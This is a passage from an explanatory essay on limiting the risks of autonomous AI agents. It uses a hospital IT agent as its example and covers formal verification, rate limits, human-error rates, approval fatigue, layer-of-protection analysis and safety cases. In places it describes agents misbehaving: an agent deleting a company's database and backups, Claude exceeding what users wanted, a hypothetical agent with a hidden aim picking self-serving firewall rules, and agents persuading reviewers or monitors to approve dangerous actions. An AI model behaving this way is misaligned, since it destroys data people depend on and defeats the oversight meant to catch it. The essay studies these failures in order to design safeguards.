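Some researchers want to go beyond software and prove limits on what an AI does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. The verifier may establish a bound on a probability, for example that part of a machine has at most a 1% chance of overheating.

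Dickson's main objection is that such a proof applies only to the model, not to the world. Engineers formally checked the design of the landing computer for NASA's Perseverance Mars rover, but proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. Dickson also argues that a model needs detailed data on starting conditions, and that a buyer can't easily confirm that a given machine is the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is just as sceptical about biology, and says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one proposal would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

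*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from within the group, argues that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it never understates the danger. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A program could screen viruses without simulating a human body, by checking each virus for proteins that might help it enter a human cell and rejecting any virus that has one. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. The paper proposes cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware to address Dickson's point about the buyer.

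This is a good answer where scientists know what they are uncertain about. But the claim that a model never understates the danger is empirical, and it could be wrong. If viruses can enter cells by a route that biologists haven't discovered, the program will approve viruses that use it. The reply acknowledges such limits and recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

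A cautious model would also restrict the hospital agent a lot. A restarted server usually comes back within minutes but occasionally never does, and the model has to include that possibility. The agent could then restart a critical server only if a working spare was available.

The group's other safeguard compares live data with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler system when the two diverge, much as in the Simplex architecture. This works only if there is time to react, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

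The reply also considers whether an AI could hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. If the verifier can prove that a solution is correct and that no other solution exists, the AI's only choice is whether to provide it. Few of the hospital's problems have only one correct solution. There are usually many acceptable sets of firewall rules, and an agent with a hidden aim could choose the one that best serves it.

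The main public test of these ideas is a programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, that in early 2024 the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In late 2025 ARIA shifted its effort from the planned machine-learning work towards the mathematical tools. In an interview that November, ARIA (2025) explained that results come faster in information technology, and that an American defence programme had shown a decade earlier that formal verification could make software meaningfully secure. The 2026 update to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications.

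ARIA has therefore moved towards the area its critics doubt least. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. Dickson agrees that AI will probably help write proofs, but expects modelling and specification to remain the hard parts. Whichever side is right about biology, verified software would help a hospital by leaving fewer flaws for an agent or an intruder to exploit.

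### What the hospital can limit

The hospital can set tight limits on anything it can count at a point that the agent can't avoid. The amounts below are invented.

| Quantity | What enforces the limit | Limit | Possible harm within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | A prepaid account | £500 a day | The agent buys something useless |
| Hosts changed | The monitor | Five an hour | One of them is the login server |
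| Data leaving | A network gateway | 1 megabyte a day | 500 patient records of 2 kilobytes each |

The spending limit is the most informative, because a pound lost is much the same whatever the agent spent it on. The data limit is the least informative, because the importance of data depends little on its size. An encryption key can be 32 bytes long, so the agent could send out thousands a day without reaching the limit.

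A change can fall within such limits and still be unwise. Suppose a supplier releases an urgent patch on a Friday evening, and other customers report that it sometimes crashes the pharmacy system. If the agent installs it, the pharmacy may be without its records for the night. If the agent waits until Monday, intruders have the weekend to exploit a known flaw. The rules allow either choice, and the better one depends on how likely an attack is, how often the patch fails and who is on duty to repair it. The hospital can limit how many servers the agent patches that evening, but it must still rely on the agent's judgement about whether to patch them.

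## Are human operators a fair standard, and does human approval help?

Before the hospital had an agent, its administrators made decisions like the Friday patch. They could run any script on any server, and nobody asked them to prove that they would cause a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years. It seems inconsistent to require that proof from software when the hospital accepted the risk from people without it.

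An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the administrators cause an outage of several days once every 200 years, and an agent doing the same work would cause one every 2,000 years. The agent's outage rate is five times the hospital's limit, but if the hospital rejects the agent, it keeps an arrangement ten times more dangerous.

### How often people make mistakes

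Engineers in the nuclear industry have estimated rates of human error for decades. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out THERP, a method that divides a job into steps and gives each step a probability of error. HEART, a quicker method from 1985, sorts tasks into nine general types. SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches, sorts them into two, diagnosis and action.

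| Task | Method | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, well-designed routine, done several times an hour | HEART | 1 in 2,500 |
| Selecting the right valve | THERP | 1 in 1,000 |
| Carrying out an action in normal conditions | SPAR-H | 1 in 1,000 |
| Restoring a system from a procedure, with some checking | HEART | 1 in 333 |
| Remembering to do a step | THERP | 1 in 100 |
| Diagnosing a problem in normal conditions | SPAR-H | 1 in 100 |
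| Responding to one of ten alarms that are sounding together | THERP | 1 in 20 |

Analysts then adjust for conditions. In HEART, a task with basic error probability $p_0$ has an adjusted probability of

$$p = p_0 \prod_j \left[(m_j - 1)\,w_j + 1\right]$$

where $m_j$ is the most that condition $j$ can multiply the error rate, and $w_j$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the condition applies. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give maximum multipliers of about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and 2.4 for the time of day. An administrator who restores a server from a written procedure at three in the morning, under half the maximum time pressure, has an error probability of 0.003 × 6 × 2.4, or about 4%.

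These numbers are rough. Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers and found only 180 that met their standard of evidence. They then used expert judgement to turn the results into multipliers. The method is more reliable for showing that fatigue and time pressure make a person more dangerous than for measuring the size of the effect.

Even so, if every mistake were a catastrophe, no plausible correction would bring people close to the hospital's limit of 1.4 catastrophic actions in 10 billion. At the lowest error rate in the table, a person taking the agent's 730,000 actions a year would make about 290 mistakes. Hospitals withstand their administrators' mistakes because most are minor and people often catch the others in time. In a worked example from the NRC, a reactor operator forgets to respond to a falling water level in a tank about once in 100 times, but an alarm gives the operator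 another chance. The operator misses the alarm one time in 20, so the tank goes unattended only about once in 2,000 times.

### Deception and sabotage

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on how easily hospital staff can be deceived. It analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees failed if they clicked the link in an email. The failure rate was 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about holiday policy. In the first month 9.7% of staff failed, and by the eighth month 56% had failed at least once, so somebody who had ignored one email could easily fall for a later one. Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

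If an attacker sent the holiday message to ten employees who reacted independently, the chance of at least one click would be about 97%. But after a click, the attacker still needs a password or a way to run malicious software, and most people in the study were not administrators. The attack success rates for agents count completed harmful actions, so comparing them directly with click rates would make people look worse than they are.

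Some administrators do deliberate harm. *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, published in 2005 by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, and most wanted revenge. Fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. The study doesn't include the number of administrators who never sabotaged anything, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of sabotage. Complaints about coding agents have the same limitation.

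These cases also weaken the argument that broad powers are acceptable because people already have them. Employers could have prevented some of the sabotage by closing accounts promptly when people left. Many organisations already stop any one administrator from deleting every backup, and a hospital that doesn't would do better to restrict its staff than to give an agent the same freedom.

### Speed, shared flaws and accountability

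An agent's speed changes the comparison in two ways. If the administrators together took 100 privileged actions a day and the agent takes 2,000, the agent has to be 20 times safer per action to cause the same number of catastrophes a year, though the extra work may also prevent some, for example by closing security holes sooner. Speed also removes the chance to recover. The operator in the NRC's example had time to hear an alarm, whereas the agent at PocketOS finished in nine seconds.

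A bigger difference appears when many hospitals buy the same agent. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have administrators who cause an outage once in 200 years. Together they will have about five outages a year, almost always at different times, so neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. An agent ten times safer would reduce the average to one outage every two years. But if one shared flaw caused all the failures, the same average could mean that all 1,000 hospitals fail on the same day once every 2,000 years, with nowhere to send the patients.

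People share weaknesses too, as the holiday email shows. Still, more than two-thirds of recipients didn't click on it, and someone who did might tell colleagues. An attacker can also rehearse on an exact copy of the model inside the hospital's agent, which isn't possible with the hospital's chief administrator.

Some insurers seem to take seriously the risk that one AI failure could cause many losses at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI supplier's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard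 policy wording, also introduced optional generative AI exclusions for use from January 2026. These exclusions don't measure how likely a mass failure is, and insurers also exclude risks because they have too little claims data to set a price or want to sell the cover separately.

The threat of punishment also works differently for agents. An administrator who sabotages a hospital can go to prison, which presumably deters some people, but an agent has no career or freedom to lose. Responsibility falls on the organisation that uses the agent. In 2024, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed. The law can therefore still give a hospital or a supplier a reason to be careful, but it protects a hospital less when the hospital's losses are far larger than its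 supplier could pay. The threat of punishment has also never done much to prevent honest mistakes, even by people.

### What agents do better

Agents have some advantages over people. They don't get tired, whereas Bell and Williams estimate that human reliability falls by about 20% for every 24 hours of lost sleep. The hospital can record every text an agent receives and every command it issues, far more than an administrator will remember a week later. It can also put an agent through the same simulated emergency 1,000 times before giving it any access, whereas a person would recognise the emergency the second time. When engineers find a flaw, they can correct it in every copy of the agent.

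These advantages matter most for fairly common mistakes, because tests and logs reveal them. Human performance is a reasonable standard for such mistakes. If the agent misconfigures fewer accounts than the staff did, and the staff can undo its mistakes, the hospital gains by using it. But we can learn very little from the human record about a failure that could disable hundreds of hospitals at once, because no administrator has ever been in a position to cause one.

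### How often people approve what an agent asks

A hospital that doesn't trust an agent's judgement can have a person approve its actions, but approving all of them isn't practical. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 requests a day would take almost 17 hours to review, and the reviewers would soon stop reading them properly.

Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85 to 99% of medical device alarms needed no action. Over three and a half years, it had received reports of 98 serious incidents involving alarms, 80 of which ended in a patient's death. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some people in a flight simulation a computer aid that was usually right. Those people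 missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Developers' figures suggest the same thing happens with agents. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure has reached 97% and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

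Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

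| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only the automated check | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through.

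Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers had little reason to care what happened to a practice environment. An administrator whose own servers are at stake would probably pay more attention. The automated check is also weaker than 89% suggests. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

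That advice is compatible with the experiment if the review is a different kind of task from clicking through prompts. *The Authority Gap*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, goes further and calls human review of fast agents a fallacy, because nobody can audit reasoning at machine speed. This is true of an agent that never waits, but a monitor outside the model can hold a dangerous action for an hour while someone reviews it and let the harmless ones through.

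### Which approvals are worth asking for

Approvals work best when there are few of them, but even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. What the reviewer sees also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. They may reject many of those plans because they dislike the approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detect danger, but it does show that people read plans and are willing to refuse them. A plan explains what the agent intends to achieve, while a single command often makes little sense by itself.

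The reviewer also needs to reach an independent judgement. Another part of the NRC's example concerns an operator who misreads a graph 1.5% of the time. If a second operator checked it independently and was equally reliable, both would get it wrong about once in 4,400 times. The NRC assumes instead that the two depend heavily on each other, and uses the formula

$$p \times \frac{1+p}{2} = 0.015 \times \frac{1.015}{2} \approx 0.0076$$

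The second operator therefore only halves the error rate. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a consultancy's summary of published studies, gives one reason: if the first person shares information with the second, the second tends to confirm the first's answer. It also cites a study in which intensive-care nurses said checks became routine and it could be hard to find a colleague to do them.

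An agent that explains why its request is safe puts the reviewer in the same position. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its automated check evaluates a request, so that the agent can't use them to get the request approved. The hospital could do something similar for human reviewers by showing them the original ticket and the proposed change before the agent's reasons.

In the previous section, the hospital agent deleted an encryption key. If it had asked for approval first and explained that no running system had used the key for a day, a busy administrator would probably have agreed. The administrator would have refused if the request had included a warning from the hospital's own backup software that last Sunday's full copy can't be read without the key and that nobody can undo the deletion. But if software can detect this, the monitor could block the deletion without asking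 a person. Human approval helps most when software can detect that an action is dangerous but can't determine whether it is justified. For example, disconnecting the login server is usually a terrible idea, but it may be the right decision during an attack.

Reversible actions rarely need approval. If the agent resets the wrong password, the help desk can reset it again, and every unnecessary request makes reviewers more likely to approve the next one without reading it. If the agent asked only about the ten actions a day that could cause a catastrophe, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

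The hospital can also use Anthropic's method to measure how good its reviewers are, by occasionally substituting a dangerous request that would never run. If it did this once a week for a year and the reviewers caught all 52 requests, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 6% of requests like those in the tests.

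## How much autonomy does a given set of safeguards justify?

Human approval would be only one of the hospital's safeguards. Suppose a policy check outside the model refuses forbidden actions, an administrator reviews the dangerous ones that remain, and the agent has no access to the backups. Each safeguard will sometimes fail, so how much the agent can be allowed to do alone depends on how often they all fail at once. Chemical engineers have a standard way to estimate that.

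### Layer-of-protection analysis

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded. Afterwards, layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) became the recommended way for British fuel depots to decide how reliable their overflow protection must be. Dow Chemical and other companies had helped to develop the method in the 1990s. An engineer estimates how often something happens that could start the accident, then multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails:

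$$F = f \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the starting event, each $p$ is the probability that one layer fails, and $F$ is the frequency of the accident. The engineer compares $F$ with a tolerable limit. *LOPA*, a short guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates, so $F$ is no more precise than that.

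*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an example like Buncefield. Workers fill a tank 50 times a year and direct the fuel to the wrong tank one time in 200, or once every four years. An alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic shut-off each fail one time in ten. An explosion also needs calm weather (3%) and delayed ignition (80%). Multiplying these gives about 6 explosions in a million years.

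The tank can overflow in four other ways, which bring the total to 22 in a million years. The limit in the example is one in 10 million years, so the depot needs another safeguard. To meet the limit for all five starting events together, that safeguard may fail only about one time in 220. An engineer who looked only at the worst starting event would buy one that fails up to one time in 60.

The failure rates engineers can claim are limited. Chambers allows them to claim no better than one failure in ten for a layer that doesn't conform to IEC 61511, the industry's safety standard. If the starting event is a faulty tank gauge, the alarm gets no credit because it relies on the same gauge. GE, which sells software for these analyses, lists the standard's requirements for a layer as independence, specificity, dependability and auditability.

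### The calculation for the hospital agent

Every input here is illustrative. Suppose the agent proposes a catastrophic action once in 100,000 actions, or 7.3 times a year. The policy check misses one in 1,000 of these, the administrator approves one in ten of those that get through, and the backups fail one time in 100. If the layers are independent, the number of catastrophes per year is

$$7.3 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 7.3 \times 10^{-6}$$

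With the safeguards, the agent would cause about 7 catastrophes in a million years, below the hospital's limit of one in 10,000 years, or 100 in a million. Without them, its rate would be 73,000 times the limit.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Catastrophes per million years | Within the limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | Yes |
| The administrator approves 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did | 63 | Yes |
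| The backups fail one time in ten | 73 | Yes |
| The agent proposes a catastrophe once in 10,000 actions | 73 | Yes |
| The policy check misses one in ten | 730 | No |

The policy check matters most because it accounts for the largest reduction in risk in the calculation. One miss in ten is also the best rate that Chambers's rule would allow for a check not built to the industrial standard. Real checks can do much worse. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents, mentions a set of rules that missed 52.9% of cases in an outside test. A narrow rule, such as one that protects a fixed list of backup systems, should do far better than rules meant to recognise every kind of bad behaviour.

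The calculation so far covers only the agent's own mistakes. Suppose an attacker also takes control of the agent once in 50 years. The attacker will look for a harmful action that the policy check permits, so the calculation should assume that the check stops none of these attacks. If the other two layers work as before, hijackings cause 20 catastrophes in a million years. That is nearly three times as many as the mistakes cause, although the mistakes are 365 times as frequent. If the attacker can also word the request so that the administrator always approves it, the figure rises to 200 and exceeds the limit.

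### When one cause defeats every layer

Suppose the hospital's inventory wrongly lists the laboratory's server as retired. This one error makes all three safeguards fail. The policy check lets the agent erase the server because it allows retired servers to be erased. The administrator sees the word "retired" and approves. The backup software stopped copying the server months ago, when its status changed.

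Engineers represent this with a common-cause factor, usually written $\beta$, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause that defeats the others too. Gas-industry guidance from IGEM applies the basic version to a pair of devices where either one is enough, so using it for three different safeguards is a simplification. If $p_1$ is the policy check's failure probability,

$$F = f\,p_1\left[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p_2\,p_3\right]$$

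The policy check misses a catastrophic action about once in 137 years. If a tenth of those misses also defeat the other layers ($\beta = 0.1$), the hospital has a catastrophe about once in 1,360 years, or 7 in 10,000 years. That is seven times the limit and 100 times the frequency if the layers failed independently.

Better backups would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from occasions when all the safeguards fail together. To meet the limit, the hospital would have to get $\beta$ below about 1.3%. Confirming this from normal operation would take more than 30,000 years, because the hospital would need to see about 240 misses by the policy check without a joint failure. It could instead test the safeguards with artificial dangerous requests, but these would reveal only the shared causes of failure that somebody had thought to test.

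*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated give no more protection than one. The failures of real safeguards are partly correlated, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how strongly. In the agent incidents that *The CASE Framework* (2026) analyses, 68% of the failures that better control of the agent itself could have stopped also involved a failure of supervision. But a collection of incidents leaves out the occasions when one safeguard failed and another worked, so it exaggerates how often safeguards fail together.

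The usual remedy is to make the safeguards as different as possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system for keeping AI within the law, divides its safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations. Adding a second language model from another supplier helps only partly, because researchers have measured correlated errors between suppliers' models. At the hospital, the backup software could keep its own list of servers instead of using the inventory. This would completely remove one shared cause of failure, and an engineer could check that it had been removed.

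### A three-layer architecture for agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue in a position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), that no single check can make an agent safe, because the facts needed to judge an action become available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before the robot moves, one layer compares its plan with its instructions and the home's policies. Another checks current conditions, such as whether a room is closed for a medical procedure. A third controls the robot's movement and stops it if somebody steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee holds with a stated probability, assuming the previous layer kept its own.

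The hospital agent would need similar checks on whether a ticket authorises a change, whether the spare server is running now, and whether clinicians can still log in during the change. The argument is convincing for actions whose safety depends on circumstances, but it matters less for an action the hospital can forbid outright, such as deleting a backup.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their formulas with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. If nobody knows how the layers' failures are related, the probability that all three succeed is at least

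$$0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$$

If the layers fail independently, the total probability of success is about 0.79. If the earlier layers also remove plans that would have caused trouble later, the success probabilities of the later layers might rise to 0.94 and 0.96, and the total to about 0.86.

The paper also mislabels an upper bound as a lower bound. The formula adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together but omits a correction for cases in which all three fail. It gives 0.830, while the exact answer from the same inputs is 0.826. An engineer who relied on it as a lower bound could overstate the robot's safety.

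These figures are far below industrial standards. At 0.86, one execution in seven is unsafe, while even the weakest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 requires equipment to fail no more than one time in ten. The hospital's limit is one catastrophic action in 7 billion. The comparison isn't exact, since "unsafe" here includes minor violations, and Bensalem and colleagues say that their numbers don't certify a real deployment. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable way to produce better estimates for agents.

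The result also differs from a LOPA calculation, in which any one layer can prevent the accident. Each of the robot's three layers guards against a different danger, so the robot is safe only if all three succeed. If the layers could all stop the same accident and failed independently, they would fail together only once in 2,500 times. An operator therefore has to establish which dangers each layer can stop before multiplying probabilities.

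### Limiting the harm when nobody knows the failure rate

The calculations above all need a failure rate for the agent or its safeguards. The hospital can also limit how much harm the agent could do if it failed every time. If the agent takes at most $r$ actions an hour, staff can stop it within $T$ hours, and one action can do harm of at most $h$, the total harm is at most

$$r \times T \times h$$

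A rate limit reduces $r$, and good monitoring reduces $T$. To reduce $h$, the hospital can limit the agent's reach, for example by giving it no access to the login server. It can also make more actions reversible. Instead of deleting an account, the agent could disable it, and separate software could delete it 30 days later unless somebody objects. (The formula assumes that harm adds up. If two servers back each other up, losing both is much worse than twice as bad as losing one.)

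Reducing the harm also makes the remaining risk easier to test. Suppose the hospital restricts the agent to one of its ten sites, which cuts the worst case from 50 deaths to five. If the hospital holds the expected number of deaths constant, it can tolerate that accident once in 1,000 years, and a trial needs 3,000 years without a failure instead of 30,000, which is still impossible. But if the limits ensure that the worst possible outcome is an hour's disruption at one clinic, the hospital might tolerate that once a month, and three months without a disruption would be enough evidence.

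The hospital would lose much of this protection if it then installed a copy of the agent at each of the ten sites, since all ten could fail on the same day. It could reduce that risk by updating one site at a time and waiting a few weeks before the next.

### Raising autonomy in stages

Many companies want to start with an agent that only gives advice and extend its powers as it proves reliable. Malik (2026), who works on networking for Microsoft Azure, describes such a system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*. It repairs network faults at a major cloud provider. The table lists the system's five levels of autonomy alongside possible uses at the hospital.

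| Level | Who acts and who checks | Possible use at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent suggests and a person acts | Deleting encryption keys |
| 1 | The agent acts after a person approves | Changing firewall rules |
| 2 | The agent acts and a person reviews it afterwards | Installing patches, up to five hosts an hour |
| 3 | The agent acts alone on approved kinds of task | Resetting ordinary users' passwords |
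| 4 | The agent also refines its own procedures | None |

The agent moves up a level only after it has met targets for a minimum period. These include how often it succeeds, how often it acts unnecessarily and how often people overrule it. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, the system automatically lowers its level for that kind. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can return to giving advice. At every level, the system limits how many devices the agent can affect at once, checks that other equipment can take over from the device under repair, and saves the old configuration so it can be restored.

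Performance targets of this kind work well for common mistakes, but a long run of successful password resets is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Lowering the agent's autonomy level after its first serious failure is also too late if that failure disables the hospital.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest a more cautious arrangement, in which the agent's level of autonomy, the actions it may take and how long it may run before a checkpoint all depend on current conditions. If the spare login server broke down, for example, the hospital agent would immediately lose permission to restart the main one, even if its record were perfect. Bilal and colleagues define each stage by the tools an agent can read from, the tools it can use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. This is more informative than a label such as "supervised", which doesn't show whether the agent can reach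 the backups.

A hospital can use LOPA to estimate how much promoting an agent would increase the risk of catastrophe. Moving from level 1 to level 2 removes the administrator's approval. With the original illustrative inputs, this raises the frequency of catastrophes tenfold to 73 in a million years, which is still within the limit. If a tenth of the policy check's misses also get past every other safeguard, the frequency rises only from about 740 to 800. But 740 is already over the limit, so the agent should not have had level 1 powers over those actions.

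Level 4 would undermine the calculation, because the agent could change the procedures that the estimates depend on. The hospital would at least have to prevent the agent from changing the policy check, the backups and the rate limits.

### What "zero critical incidents" can show

Malik reports that the Azure system resolves more than 90% of well-understood types of incidents without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It acts unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. Malik also reports no critical incidents and no actions that affected more of the network than the system had predicted.

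This is useful evidence that a large company can run such an agent on real equipment. But Malik doesn't define "critical" or give the number of actions, and says only that deployment took "multiple months". If the system ran for six months without a critical incident, that would rule out only rates above about six a year. If it took a million actions without one, that would rule out only rates above about one in 330,000 actions, which is roughly 20,000 times the hospital's limit.

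The result also reflects the whole system, including its safeguards and the network's spare equipment. Azure's agent can shut down a faulty router because the system has checked that other routers will carry the traffic. A hospital with only one pharmacy server can't assume that the same agent would do equally well there. Malik requires several runs of a model to agree on critical decisions, but those runs aren't independent, since a flaw in the model could cause the same error in all of them.

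The most useful addition to the report would be the number of harmful actions each safeguard stopped and, for each action, how many other safeguards had already missed it. If a company published these numbers, others could estimate $\beta$ without waiting for a catastrophe.

### A safety case for one deployment

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has a chapter on safety cases. According to ONR guidance that refers to common-cause failure, inspectors also assess whether safeguards are duplicated, different from one another and physically separate.

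The hospital's safety case would first identify the model version, its instructions, its tools and credentials, and the sites where it works. It would then state the tolerable frequency of catastrophe and who accepted that frequency. It would list the ways a catastrophe could start, including errors, attacks, unwanted goals and combinations of individually harmless actions, and explain how the hospital searched for them.

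| Claim | Evidence | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change more than five hosts an hour or touch the backups | A proof of the monitor's rules and a search for ways round it | The agent gets a new tool, credential or connection |
| Staff can restore clinical systems in time | Full restoration drills | A drill fails or the hospital installs a new clinical system |
| Administrators refuse most dangerous requests | Test requests mixed with real ones | The share they refuse falls |
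| No likely cause defeats every safeguard | A map of the data, accounts and software that the safeguards share | Any shared part changes |
| Catastrophes happen less than once in 10,000 years | A LOPA calculation with a range of values for each input | Any claim above fails |

Bilal and colleagues propose a similar document, an "operational assurance contract", which specifies the tools, evidence, independent checks, action budgets, rollback duties and audit records for each level of autonomy. They label it their own synthesis, so its appearance in a survey isn't evidence that hospitals or cloud companies have found it effective.

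Safety cases can look rigorous but rest on weak assumptions. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 analyses that British fuel sites had submitted after the Buncefield explosion. Many failed to show that their protection layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to share a level sensor or a controller. None described how the analysts had identified the starting events. Only one tested how much its conclusion depended on an uncertain input, and another wrongly counted staff training as a physical condition that made an explosion less likely. Established companies made these mistakes when analysing a well-understood accident, so a hospital with a new kind of software should expect to make similar ones.

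An outside reviewer could catch some of them, particularly one who looks for a single event that would make several claims false at once. The reviewer should also ask how the hospital would manage without the agent. If the agent has handled every firewall change for three years, the staff may no longer be able to take over when they need to switch it off.

The hospital would have to review the case whenever the supplier released a new model. The proof about five hosts an hour and the results of the restoration drills would still hold. But the estimate of 7.3 catastrophic proposals a year came from the old model, and the new one might write explanations that administrators find more persuasive. Until the hospital had repeated its tests with the new model, it could move the agent's patching from level 2 back to level 1.

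## Are there uses for which no failure rate is acceptable?

A safety case states how often a catastrophe may happen and who accepted that frequency. Some people argue that no frequency is acceptable for certain uses. They may mean that the tolerable rate is zero, that a tolerable rate exists but nobody can show that an agent meets it, or that a person has to make the decision however reliable the agent is. People often hold more than one of these views, but answering each would require different evidence.

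| Claim | Would proof of a very low failure rate answer it? | Would a limit that rules out the catastrophe answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tolerable rate is zero | No | Yes |
| Nobody can show that the rate is low enough | Yes | Yes |
| A person must decide | No | Only if the limit leaves the decision to a person |

### Is the tolerable rate ever zero?

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the best-known argument for a failure rate of zero. They argue that society should never risk what they call ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover, such as the extinction of a species. In their example, someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin will almost certainly survive, and can then use the same reasoning to take it again. If this goes on for long enough, ruin is practically certain. They conclude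 that policymakers should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

The mathematics supports this only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly. If $p_t$ is the chance of ruin in year $t$ for a society that has survived until then, its chance of surviving $n$ years is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

As long as no single year makes ruin certain, the chance of avoiding ruin falls to zero in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. The following three examples all start with a risk of 1% a year.

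| Yearly risk | Chance of ruin within 100 years | Chance of ruin eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%...) | 5% | 100% |

In the last row, ruin is eventually certain, but its probability takes about $7 \times 10^{29}$ years to reach 50%. A policymaker therefore needs to know how soon ruin is likely, as well as whether it is eventually certain.

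AI agents could fit any of these rows. Engineers fix flaws, which lowers the risk per action, but companies also give agents more work. If the risk per action halves every year while the number of actions doubles, the yearly risk stays the same.

The argument is more persuasive against somebody who dismisses each risk separately. If a government accepts 10,000 independent risks of one in 10,000 because each is small, the chance that at least one of them leads to ruin is 63%. But the government could avoid this without insisting on zero risk. It could set a tolerable total risk of ruin and divide it among the possible causes, as officials did when they set the limits for Concorde.

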